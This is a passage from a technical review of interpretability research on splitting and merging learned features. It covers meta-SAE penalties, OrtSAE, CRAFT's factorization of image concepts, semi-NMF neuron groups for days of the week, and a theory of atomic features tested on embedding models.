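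$$\varphi = \frac{n N_{ij} - N_i N_j}{\sqrt{N_i (n - N_i)\, N_j (n - N_j)}}$$

If two features each fire on 100 of 1,000 tokens, chance would make them fire together on about 10. φ is 0 if they fire together on exactly 10 tokens, 0.5 if on 55, and 1 if on all 100. If they never fire together, φ is −0.11.

Levinson averaged the absolute value of φ over all of the roughly 209 million pairs of features. Most values in a large dictionary are tiny. About 76% were slightly negative, and even the most strongly linked pairs reached only about 0.13. Levinson reasons that many features overlap subtly because each blends several subspaces of the activation space. If the penalty splits these blends into their parts, many small correlations should shrink, and the average should fall.

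### Results on GPT-2 large

The main experiment used activations from layer 20 of GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers. The main SAE was trained on activations from 100 million tokens of web text and had 20,480 features, with an average of 64 active per token. The meta-SAE had 1,800 base features, with eight per direction. Levinson compared nine settings of the penalty with a "solo" SAE, which was identical but trained without a meta-SAE. Each table cell gives the change in average co-occurrence, then the change in reconstruction error.

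| Penalty strength | σ² = 0.3 | σ² = 1 | σ² = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ₂ = 0.1 | −1.9%, +2.0% | −3.8%, +3.5% | −3.5%, +1.8% |
| λ₂ = 0.3 | −1.5%, +5.5% | −7.5%, +9.3% | −4.4%, +5.7% |
| λ₂ = 1 | +3.8%, +13.1% | +2.8%, +19.6% | +2.6%, +13.5% |

Levinson selected the setting that reduced co-occurrence the most, by 7.5%, though it also raised reconstruction error by 9.3%. Replacing GPT-2's real activations with this SAE's reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the solo SAE. That increase is about a quarter larger, though the difference is small next to the model's total loss.

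As a control, Levinson trained the two SAEs together but set λ₂ to 0. This had no systematic effect on co-occurrence, reconstruction or interpretability, so the penalty itself must cause the changes. Levinson also states that the effect grows steadily with the strength of the penalty, but in the table the strongest penalty made co-occurrence worse at every σ².

The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. The 7.5% is relative to a solo SAE with an average |φ| of 0.00227. Four other solo SAEs averaged 0.00215, with a spread of about 0.00001. The jointly trained SAE averages about 0.00210, so its advantage over those four is about 2.3%. That difference is well outside their spread, but the original baseline is also well outside it, in the other direction, and Levinson does not explain why. The reported significance test is little help, because it treats 209 million pairs from a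 single pair of SAEs as separate observations.

The second measure was fuzzing. In Levinson's version, the judge sees a real example and one in which random tokens have replaced the strongest ones, and has to pick the real one. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. The average rose from 0.230 to 0.248, or from about 61.5% correct choices to about 62.4%.

Levinson paired each feature in one SAE with its closest available counterpart in the other, for 20,456 pairs. With so many pairs, the average gain from joint training is statistically clear, but the jointly trained feature scored higher in only 51.6% of them. The paired features are not always two versions of the same feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* used the same kind of matching and found many "orphans", features whose assigned partner was fairly unrelated.

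### "Too" and "let"

Levinson illustrates the effect with words that have several uses. One feature of the solo SAE fired on "too" whether it meant excess ("too hot") or "also" ("me too"). The jointly trained SAE had two features in its place, one for excess in contexts of regret or a bad outcome, and one for "too" at the end of a sentence that adds something. Their φ with the original feature was 0.710 and 0.799, respectively.

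Those two numbers show that the split is incomplete. If two features never fired together, the squares of their correlations with a third could not add up to more than 1. Here they add up to 1.14, so the two "too" features must often fire on the same tokens. Their φ with each other must be at least 0.14, about as high as for the strongest pairs Levinson reports within a dictionary. The new features were also harder to describe, scoring 0.681 and 0.174 on fuzzing, against 0.727 for the original.

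The solo feature for "let" became three features:

| Use of "let" | φ with the solo feature | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|
| suggestion or invitation ("Let's go") | 0.692 | 0.646 |
| change of topic ("Let me now turn to") | 0.486 | 0.273 |
| permission | 0.435 | 0.497 |

These three could be mutually exclusive, because the squares add up to about 0.90. The original scored 0.641, so one new feature matched it and the other two did worse.

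Both examples look much like ordinary feature splitting. Levinson argues that the new features are not merely specialized, because genuine separation predicts a solo feature that fires together with several distinct joint features, as the examples show. But ordinary splitting predicts the same thing. In the Einstein team's work on the word "talk", the narrower features had more parts than the broader ones. Two features for two senses of "too" may likewise share a part for the word itself.

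Results on Gemma 2 9B, a larger Google model, were weaker. The SAEs had 65,536 features and had not finished training when Levinson compared the settings, and the changes in co-occurrence were small and mixed. The strongest penalty again raised co-occurrence. Only one of the six settings clearly improved fuzzing scores, by 8.6% on a sample of about 1,000 features, and it increased reconstruction error by 8.2%. The same setting did best on GPT-2 large, which is mildly encouraging.

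Levinson's cleanest Gemma example is "cookies", which split into a feature for baking and two for web tracking. By the same arithmetic as for "too", the baking feature and one of the web features must have a φ of at least 0.32.

### Does less firing together mean fewer parts?

The "blue square" example is a useful test of this inference. Suppose all nine combinations of colour and shape are equally likely. In the dictionary of nine compound features, no two fire together, so every pair has a φ of −0.125 and the average absolute value is 0.125.

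In the dictionary of six simple features, a colour and a shape are independent, so their φ is 0. Two colours never occur together, and neither do two shapes, so each of these pairs has a φ of −0.5. Six of the 15 pairs are like this, so the average absolute value of φ is 0.2. By Levinson's measure, the compound dictionary is better.

This example shows that average co-occurrence can fall while features become more compound. Real dictionaries are much larger, and the example does not show that the GPT-2 result is misleading. Simple features can also fire together because their concepts occur together. If scientists in the training text are often famous, separate features for "scientist" and "famous" should have a positive φ, and merging them would remove it.

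Firing rates can also affect φ, although Levinson argues that φ corrects for them. The correction works for independent features, whose φ is 0 at any firing rate. But for features that never fire together, φ depends entirely on the rates. It is −0.11 if each fires on 10% of tokens and −0.01 if each fires on 1%. Levinson found similar firing rates in the two SAEs, and the drop in φ came mainly from positively correlated pairs. Firing rates therefore probably don't explain the result, but the formula alone doesn't rule them out.

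A more direct test would be to train a fresh meta-SAE on the finished dictionary and check whether it explains less than one trained on the solo SAE's dictionary, but Levinson does not report this.

### OrtSAE: separating neighbouring directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, did run that test, on a simpler method. OrtSAE has no meta-SAE during training. At each step it divides the features at random into chunks of 8,192, finds each direction's most similar neighbour within its chunk, and penalizes the square of their cosine similarity:

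$$L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i \in C_k} \Big(\max_{j \in C_k,\, j \neq i} \cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

K is the number of chunks and Cₖ is one of them. Comparing all pairs at once would take too much computation for a large dictionary, but because the chunks change at every step, the penalty can eventually apply to any pair of similar directions.

The two penalties discourage different kinds of overlap. A direction that mixes eight perpendicular parts equally has a similarity of only 0.35 to each, so OrtSAE penalizes it lightly. A meta-SAE that allows eight parts could rebuild it completely, which would put Levinson's penalty at its maximum. OrtSAE also separates two similar directions when no other feature resembles them. Levinson's penalty may miss such a pair, because a meta-SAE with 1,800 base features has little room for a pattern that only two features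 share.

On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a meta-SAE explained 49% of the variance in an ordinary SAE's decoder directions and 34% of the variance in OrtSAE's. OrtSAE explained almost as much of the activation variance as the ordinary SAE did (83.6% versus 84.3%). In one example, an ordinary feature that fired only on "Queen" was a combination of two OrtSAE features, one for the word "Queen" and one for royal titles. This is more like splitting an Einstein feature into its parts than the "too" example is.

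Levinson did not compare the two methods experimentally. Random directions share no structure, so they would do best on the meta-SAE test, which limits what passing it shows. OrtSAE's directions are almost as far apart as random ones.

Interpretability scores don't establish whether the features are meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while holding their directions or encoder weights at or near random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automatic interpretation, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Because partly random SAEs score nearly as well, a gain from 0.230 to 0.248 on a related test is weak evidence that features have become atomic.

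### When overlap is part of the model

Both penalties discourage overlap between directions, but some of that overlap may reflect how the model stores related concepts rather than a defect of the SAE. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. The networks gave overlapping directions to words that occur together. "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas", and the directions for the months formed a circle because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. In 81% of test passages containing "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better with the other words present than when "Beatles" was the only input.

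"December" and "Christmas" can therefore be separate concepts, neither containing the other, and still have overlapping directions. A penalty that forces those directions apart moves the SAE's features away from the directions the model uses. Levinson gives much the same explanation for why the strongest penalty failed.

Evidence from language models fits this account, though it is less direct. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, grouped about 16,000 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B by how often they fired in the same passages. Features in the same group also lay far closer together in activation space than chance would predict, and φ predicted their position better than four other measures of co-occurrence. Some of that closeness could come from compound features with shared parts. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids uncertainty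 about what SAE features mean by using features paired with human ratings. It reports that language models encode relations between concepts through overlapping directions, but only for a relatively small set.

A gentler penalty may avoid some of the damage. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduce the penalty on features that fire rarely or weakly, because a uniform penalty can push them off valid directions before they stabilize. When the team applied its penalty to every pair of features, reconstruction got much worse and the directions ended up more alike, a failure similar to Levinson's at λ₂ = 1. The team warns that even the gentler version may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned.

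## Repeated factorization: image patches and days of the week

Before sparse autoencoders became the usual tool, many researchers looked for concepts with matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of activations as the product of two smaller tables. Factorizing again, using the results of the first factorization, can build a hierarchy of concepts. In 2022 a team studying image classifiers did this to split broad concepts into narrower ones, and in 2025 a team studying language models used it to merge narrow features into broader ones.

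### Factorization with non-negative coefficients

Suppose a network processes three small pieces of an image, called crops, and each crop produces a value on each of three neurons. In the matrix on the left, each row is a crop and each column is a neuron:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\\2&2&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The far-right matrix holds two patterns, p = (2, 1, 0) and q = (0, 1, 3). The middle matrix holds the coefficients, which are the amounts of each pattern in each crop. The first crop's activations are p, the second's are q, and the third's are p + q. Real activations never fit exactly, so an algorithm looks for the patterns and coefficients that give the smallest squared error. For 1,000 crops and 2,000 neurons, 25 patterns and their coefficients take 75,000 numbers instead of 2 million.

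Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative numbers in either factor, so each crop is a sum of parts that cannot cancel one another. If coefficients could be negative, the mixture (2, 2, 3) could count as a basic pattern. Together with q, it would explain the data equally well, because the first crop equals (2, 2, 3) minus q.

NMF works only if the activations are never negative, which holds for many image classifiers but not for most layers of a language model. Semi-NMF keeps the coefficients non-negative but lets the patterns contain negative numbers. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) used it for this reason. Semi-NMF also has more possible solutions than NMF. In the example, (4, 1, −3) and q rebuild the matrix exactly, and the first crop is half of (4, 1, −3) plus half of q.

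Finding the best factorization exactly is too hard for large matrices. Algorithms instead fix one matrix, improve the other, and alternate until the error stops falling. The result can depend on the starting values.

### CRAFT: splitting a concept in an earlier layer

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) used NMF to explain the decisions of image classifiers, mainly ResNet50V2, a network trained to sort photographs into ImageNet categories. The paper appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023.

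To explain a class such as "chain saw", the team collects images that the network assigns to that class, correctly or not. It cuts random crops from them, enlarges each crop to full size and records its activations in a late layer. NMF then finds 25 patterns in these activations. A person looks at the crops with the highest coefficients for each pattern to see what it stands for. Some of the "chain saw" patterns seemed to stand for the engine, the blade, human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks.

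This can explain why the network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, and people in the shovel photographs often wear ski pants while clearing snow.

Some concepts remain hard to understand because the last layers of a classifier push all images of a class towards the same activation, which blends concepts. To split a blended concept, Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it, record their activations in an earlier layer, and run NMF again on those. Each resulting pattern is a sub-concept.

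CRAFT breaks up the set of images that express a concept, whereas a meta-SAE breaks up a feature's direction. CRAFT's sub-concepts are directions in the earlier layer's activation space, so they cannot be added together to see how much of the parent concept they explain. The data also shrinks quickly, since a second split uses a tenth of the crops and a third split uses a hundredth.

### Scoring a concept's importance

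A pattern that people recognize may play no part in the network's decision. CRAFT therefore scores each concept by disturbing it. It multiplies every concept's coefficient by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, runs the rest of the network and records the score Y for the class. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

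Mᵢ is the random number for concept i, and M with the subscript ~i stands for all the others. The numerator is the average variance of Y when everything except concept i is held fixed. If Y = 3M₁ + M₂, the two indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If Y = M₁M₂, so that each concept matters only when the other is present, both indices are 4/7, or about 0.57. The indices can add up to more than 1 because each includes the concept's interactions with the others.

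Earlier methods ranked concepts by the gradient of the class score, which is often noisy. Fel and colleagues removed concepts one at a time from more than 100,000 images, in order of importance. The class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the gradient ranking.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by an overlapping team, suggests that the Sobol index is unnecessary in the most common case, the layer just before the output. The class score there is a weighted sum of the activations, and the team proved that four simpler scores rank concepts optimally for such tests. The Sobol index there is proportional to the square of a concept's contribution, so a concept that strongly lowers the score ranks as high as one that raises it by the same amount.

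The follow-up also found that importance scores became less faithful in earlier layers, where CRAFT looks for sub-concepts. It recommends applying NMF only to the layer just before the output.

### Did splitting help people?

Fel and colleagues ran two sets of experiments with people. In the first, online participants saw images with the classifier's answer and an explanation, then predicted its answers on new images without explanations. The measure, called utility, is their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had never seen explanations.

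When the classifier had a hidden bias in telling huskies from wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53, compared with 1.34 for the best method that only highlights regions of the image. When the classifier identified plants from their leaves, CRAFT led only 1.15 to 1.13. On two species of fox it scored 0.87, so people did worse with its explanations than without any, and no other method beat that baseline either.

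These results concern CRAFT as a whole. To test the splitting step, the team recruited 73 volunteers, 36 of whom worked in machine learning. In the intruder test, volunteers saw five crops from the same class, four from one concept and one from another, and picked the odd one out. Each person did this 15 times with concepts and 15 times with sub-concepts. In the choice test, volunteers saw a crop that belonged to both a sub-concept and its parent, and said which group it fitted better.

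| Result | Machine learning experts | Other volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder among concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the intruder among sub-concepts | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| Preferred the sub-concept to its parent | 76.1% | 75.0% |

Guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time, so the original concepts were already fairly coherent. Splitting improved the results by about five percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant for the other volunteers (p = 0.043) but not for the experts (p = 0.18).

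The preference for sub-concepts is much clearer, but it is also easier to obtain. A sub-concept is a narrower group of similar images, and a crop from a narrow group will usually fit better there than in a broader one. Grouping the parent's crops by colour might have produced the same preference. The study didn't test any other way of splitting concepts, such as a second factorization in the same layer, so it doesn't show that the preference came from going to an earlier layer.

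To check that the concepts depend on what the network has learned, Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a network with random weights. The resulting concepts mostly grouped crops by colour.

### What later vision work changed

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, replaced the square crops with segments that follow the edges of objects, produced by a separate segmentation model. They also let a concept occupy several dimensions instead of one direction. An additional subspace holds whatever the concepts don't cover, so the contributions of the concepts and this subspace add up exactly to the class score. CRAFT does not measure how much of a decision its concepts leave unexplained.

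In their study, 41 participants chose which of five concepts matched a highlighted part of an image. They were right 70% of the time with the new method, compared with 43% and 31% with two older ones. The study did not include CRAFT in the comparison, and the new method has no recursive step.

Vision researchers also adopted SAEs, partly because SAEs can learn from small batches of data. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) points out that NMF and similar methods normally can't, which makes them hard to apply to very large collections. But SAE features vary between training runs, so the paper proposes tying them to the data to make them more stable. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the stability reported for this method to runs sharing the same starting values and to how researchers measured agreement.

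### Language model features as groups of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) returned to factorization for language models in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. The paper appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026 under a new title, *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*.

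They worked on the MLP, the block of neurons inside each layer of a language model. Each neuron j has an output aⱼ and a fixed vector vⱼ. The block multiplies each vector by its neuron's output and adds the sum to the activation that passes from layer to layer:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Shafran and colleagues put the neuron outputs for many tokens into a matrix A, with one column per token, and applied semi-NMF, which they abbreviate as SNMF:

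$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of Z is a feature, meaning a list of weights that says which neurons tend to be active together. Y says how strongly each feature is present on each token. To keep the groups small, the algorithm sets all but the largest 1% of a feature's weights to zero at every step. Adding up the neurons' vectors with those weights gives a direction f in the model's main activation space, which researchers can use for steering:

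$$f = \sum_j z_j v_j$$

Every feature here has to be a combination of the model's own neurons, whereas an SAE can learn any direction. The approach also offers a simple explanation for polysemantic neurons, since a neuron that belongs to several groups will respond to several concepts. Y records which tokens each feature came from, which helps with naming the features.

### Detection and steering

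The main data set was very small, with 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini had written to illustrate 20 concepts. The team used them to extract 100 to 400 features in several layers of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The test of whether a feature detects its concept uses sentences written by GPT-4o-mini. The model describes the feature from its strongest examples, then writes five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. Each sentence is assigned the highest cosine similarity between the feature and any of its tokens' activations. The score is the logarithm of the average for the fitting sentences divided by the average for the neutral ones, so it is positive when the feature responds more to its own concept.

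More than 75% of the SNMF features scored above zero, though a positive score is easy to get because the neutral sentences were supposed to be about a completely unrelated topic. As a group, the features matched or beat publicly available SAEs trained on the output of the same MLPs, and did better than 100-feature SAEs trained on the same 200 sentences. The second comparison is weak because the small SAEs were hard to train and many of their features never fired. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of them to find good settings and still think more tuning could help.

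In the steering test, the model continued the words "I think that" while the researchers amplified one feature. They generated eight continuations at each of seven strengths, for both the feature and its opposite, or 112 in all. GPT-4o-mini gave each continuation two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how well it expressed the concept and one for fluency. The main score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either is low, and the researchers kept the best result for each feature.

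SNMF beat the SAEs in every layer tested. It also often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. This is notable because SNMF learns without labels, and SAEs have done badly against supervised tools. But the absolute scores were modest. In Llama, the average ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in the best layer tested, on a scale with a maximum of 2.

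The concept definitions also favour SNMF over difference-in-means. In later layers, GPT-4o-mini described each SNMF feature from the words that the feature's own direction makes more or less likely. The feature was then tested on whether it steered the model towards that description. Difference-in-means learned the same concept less directly, from 72 sentences about it and 72 neutral ones.

### Merging days into a week

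The recursive step treats the features themselves as data. Shafran and colleagues factorize the feature matrix Z into a smaller set of features, then factorize that set in turn:

$$A \approx Z_0 Y_0, \qquad Z_0 \approx Z_1 Y_1, \qquad Z_1 \approx Z_2 Y_2, \ \dots$$

In the example, the number of features fell from 400 to 200, then 100, then 50. A final round of training adjusts all the matrices together so that their product still rebuilds the original activations.

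As with a meta-SAE, each factorization has to produce fewer features than the last, or it could return the same ones. *Deep matrix factorizations* (2020), a survey of such repeated methods, gives the same advice, based on a comparison with autoencoders, whose middle layer is usually the smallest.

A small example shows why merging produces broader concepts. Suppose the Saturday feature has weights (3, 2, 1, 0) on four neurons and the Sunday feature has (3, 2, 0, 1). If one feature must replace both, the best choice is their average, (3, 2, 0.5, 0.5). The average keeps the full weights on the two neurons the days share, but halves each day's weight on the neuron that distinguishes it from the other.

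Shafran and colleagues ran the procedure on GPT-2 small with 200 sentences about days, months and other units of time. Features for single days merged into features for parts of the week, including one that responded to "Saturday", "Sunday" and "weekend", and these merged into "day of the week". They describe this merging as the reverse of feature splitting in SAEs. They also show hierarchies for dining and music, from a more general set of 873 sentences, but say that they picked these examples by hand from a larger pool.

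CRAFT splits concepts downwards using the images' activations in an earlier layer, so it can recover distinctions that later layers erase. SNMF merges features upwards within one layer, using only the features it has already found, so each step can only lose detail, but the loss is measurable. The upward step is mathematically close to a meta-SAE, so here too "day of the week" can count either as a part of Saturday or as a category above it.

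### Shared neurons and private neurons

If the model builds "Saturday" from a general day concept plus something more specific, the features for different days should share some neurons. Shafran and colleagues compared the most heavily weighted neurons of the seven day features and found some that all seven shared. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the weekdays, and none of the days shared many with randomly chosen features.

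They then tested the groups by intervening in a larger model, GPT-2 large. After the prompt "I think that", they amplified either the core neurons or the neurons belonging to only one day, and measured the change in the logit of each day's name. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before it converts scores into probabilities. If one word's logit rises by 1 relative to another's, the odds of the first word over the second multiply by about 2.7. The third column averages the six other days.

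| Day | Own neurons: change for that day | Own neurons: average change for the other days | Core neurons: change for that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +2.0 | −0.8 | +5.8 |
| Tuesday | +0.5 | −2.7 | +5.7 |
| Wednesday | +2.5 | −3.1 | +5.4 |
| Thursday | +4.5 | −0.6 | +5.8 |
| Friday | +1.3 | −2.4 | +6.0 |
| Saturday | +2.4 | −0.3 | +5.4 |
| Sunday | +2.6 | −1.2 | +4.7 |

The core neurons raised every day by a similar amount. Each day's own neurons raised that day and lowered the others in 40 of 42 cases. In one of the two exceptions, Saturday's neurons also raised Sunday by 0.7, which fits the idea of a weekend group. For Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday, the day's own neurons worked more by lowering the other days than by raising their own.

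This is better evidence for parts than the Einstein experiment, because the shared part came from the model's own neurons and had the effect expected from its name. But the published results cover only the names of days, so they don't show whether the core neurons also raise "January" or "morning". Days of the week are also an unusually tidy case, a closed set of seven words that appear in nearly identical contexts. The team chose units of time because earlier work had found structure there.

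### Is splitting a property of the model?

Shafran and colleagues conclude that feature splitting may reflect how a model combines neurons to make specific concepts, and is not necessarily a by-product of SAE training. To see whether the pattern extends beyond days, they ran a two-step factorization on the set of 873 sentences, first with 500 features and then with 200. They linked each broad "parent" feature to the narrower "children" that contributed most to it. Then they amplified each feature separately and listed the words it promoted most.

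On average, 46% of the words that children promoted in Llama were also among the parent's top 50, and 37% in Gemma. When the team paired parents with random features instead, the overlap was 5% in Llama and 0% in Gemma. Children of the same parent promoted almost entirely different words from one another. The team takes this as strong evidence that the hierarchies belong to the model and are not artifacts of the factorization.

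The control does not rule out an artifact, however. A merged feature is roughly a blend of its children, so it should promote some of the same words whatever the children are. Blending a feature for trumpets with one for tax law would give a parent that promotes both kinds of words and easily beats random pairing. Comparing the real parents with blends of arbitrary features would be a fairer test. The lack of overlap between the children's words would also be expected if the children were unrelated.

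The weekday experiment avoids this problem because it tested the shared neurons separately from the private ones. But neither experiment examined features that an SAE had split. SAEs may split some features into parts the model uses and split others only because of how the SAEs are trained, as when they divide a yes-or-no attribute that has no parts. This would be consistent with the claim that splitting is not necessarily a training artifact.

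### Scale and starting values

All the SNMF experiments used at most 500 features, while a typical SAE has tens of thousands or millions. Shafran and colleagues leave open whether the method works with thousands of features, and what level of detail it would find there. *DUNE* (2026) was limited to 400,000 tokens because its semi-NMF software keeps a coefficient for every feature on every token in the graphics processor's memory. With 10,000 features, the coefficients alone for that many tokens would take about 16 gigabytes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that semi-NMF can compete with SAEs in small tests but that large, systematic comparisons are still scarce.

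Shafran and colleagues warn that different starting values may also lead to different solutions. They compared random values with two more careful ways of starting and found similar detection and steering scores. In Llama's best layer for steering, the three methods averaged 0.41, 0.45 and 0.47, while scores for individual features varied by about 0.3. The main difference was speed, with the fastest method needing fewer than half as many steps as starting from random values.

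The three runs may have found different features despite their similar scores. In the small example at the start of this section, (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, −3) were equally good answers. Forcing most weights to zero should exclude many such alternatives, but the comparison did not measure how well the features from different runs matched. If the features differ, the hierarchy built on them could differ too.

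In its next project, the team dropped the assumption that a concept is a single direction. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) describes activation space as a collection of regions, each with a centre and its own main directions of variation. The team trained large decompositions of this kind for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, and these often steered better than SAEs. A region can represent a concept with several dimensions, such as the days of the week, which form a circle in some models. A hierarchy of single directions can only approximate such a concept.

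## Atoms and molecules: the case for a fixed set of base features

In the experiments so far, the parts that researchers found depended on choices such as the size of a dictionary or an algorithm's starting values. In October 2026 Peng and colleagues, at Cornell University, argued in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a fixed set of base features still exists, and that ordinary SAEs recover more of it as they grow. If they are right, researchers could find the basic units largely by training bigger dictionaries with suitable settings.

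### The postulate

The theory starts from an exact version of the linear representation hypothesis. For every input x, the network's list of numbers f(x) is a sum:

$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M$$

The a's are M fixed directions of length one, called atomic directions. The z's are the strengths of the atomic features, or atoms, in that input. They are never negative, and at most K of them are nonzero. Peng and colleagues compare the system to a language, where M is the number of words in the dictionary and K is the most words any description needs.

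A further condition makes it possible to recover the strengths from the activation. For any list of coefficients v with at most 2K nonzero entries,

$$\lVert v_1 a_1 + \dots + v_M a_M \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$$

where γ is a fixed positive number. This means that no combination of up to 2K atomic directions can cancel out. Suppose two different descriptions, each using K features, gave the same activation. Subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2K features that adds up to zero, which the condition forbids. Within one dictionary, then, each activation has only one description. But a different dictionary might still describe the activations equally well.

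### Why a rival dictionary does worse

The first theorem compares the atomic dictionary with any other dictionary that also reproduces every activation exactly. No such dictionary gives shorter descriptions. One with the same number of features and the same description length must be the atomic dictionary with its features reordered. If a dictionary has fewer features, it must use at least 2K of them on some inputs. When K is 50, for example, a dictionary with even one fewer feature needs at least 100 features to describe some input.

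To prove the claim about smaller rivals, Peng and colleagues link each atom to the rival features that rebuild it. If the rival always used fewer than 2K features, any K atoms together would link to fewer than 2K rival features. A counting argument shows that each atom can then be paired with a different rival feature, so the rival cannot have fewer features than there are atoms. The team proved restricted versions of its theorems, used AI to prove the final versions, and checked the results in the proof-checking language Lean.

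A dictionary smaller than the atomic one usually needs far more than twice as many features on some input. For almost every choice of atomic directions in 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary one-tenth smaller would need more than 300 features.

The team illustrates the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk from their window every day and whose dictionary has room for very few words. This person might coin the word "sidewalktree", which saves space in the dictionary and shortens the daily description. But describing a tree standing alone would then require a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk. The dictionary would be as large as one containing "tree" and "sidewalk", and describing the lone tree would take two words instead of one.

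The theorem is consistent with the "blue square" example, in which compound features were sparser than simple ones, because it requires varied inputs. Every combination of K atoms must occur, with strengths that vary independently. The compound feature reconstructs the activation exactly only if "blue" and "square" are always equally strong. If blue has strength 1 and square has strength 0.5, the compound's closest approximation is 0.75 of each, which loses a tenth of the activation's squared length. Adding more compounds would cover more ratios, but no finite number would cover them all.

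Whether real networks favour atoms or compounds depends partly on how freely their concepts vary in strength. The theorem has little bearing on a yes-or-no attribute that has about the same strength whenever it is present. Mutually exclusive concepts such as red and blue also violate its assumptions, because they never occur together.

### What an undersized dictionary recovers

Nobody knows M, and it is probably much larger than the dictionaries that researchers train. Those dictionaries also rebuild activations only approximately. The second theorem, called the recovery principle, shows that they should contain some of the atoms anyway. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary of size m recovers every atom for which

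$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. To recover an atom means that some feature points in almost the same direction and fires on almost the same inputs. The condition holds for atoms that are common compared with everything the dictionary has to leave out. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, and the list of recovered atoms extends from the most common towards the rarer ones.

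The result assumes that the SAE uses the right K and that its error is within a fixed factor of the best possible. It also assumes that, for any two atoms, each often appears without the other. If "scientist" and "famous" always occurred together, nothing in the data could separate them.

If the share of inputs that contain an atom falls with the square of the atom's rank, the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only like √m, where m is the number of features in the dictionary. For a dictionary of 10,000 features, it might cover about 100 atoms. On artificial data with planted atoms, the team's SAEs recovered a much larger fraction than guaranteed.

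If there is a fixed set of base features, three testable predictions follow. Many features of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both sets of texts. Sufficiently large dictionaries should contain both general features and their narrower versions, so a general feature that disappears through splitting should return in a larger dictionary.

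### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, mainly for searching and comparing texts. They used Google's gemini-embedding-2, with 3,072 numbers per text, and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with 4,096. They trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of about 90 million texts. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, with 32 active features per text in the smallest and 128 in the largest.

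Two features counted as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and each feature could have only one partner. The table shows the percentage of features with a match in every larger dictionary. Because the smaller dictionaries originally had stricter sparsity limits, the team also retrained them with 128 active features.

| Dictionary size | Gemini, original limit | Gemini, 128 active | Nemotron, original limit | Nemotron, 128 active |
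|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

At 4,096 features, the size the team highlights, about 70% of features had matches in all five larger dictionaries. When the team instead matched features by how similarly they fired, the figure was 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron. In the simulations with planted atoms and the correct K, it was above 90%, even with a stricter threshold. The embedding results therefore fit the theory less closely than artificial data built to satisfy it.

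The pattern among the surviving features does fit the idea of a fixed set of base features. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 features, a randomly chosen feature with matches in every larger dictionary was more common than a randomly chosen one without them about 80–92% of the time. Larger dictionaries also kept a similar number of broad features and added more narrow ones. In K-means clustering, which assigns each text to exactly one group, all the groups instead shrank as their number grew.

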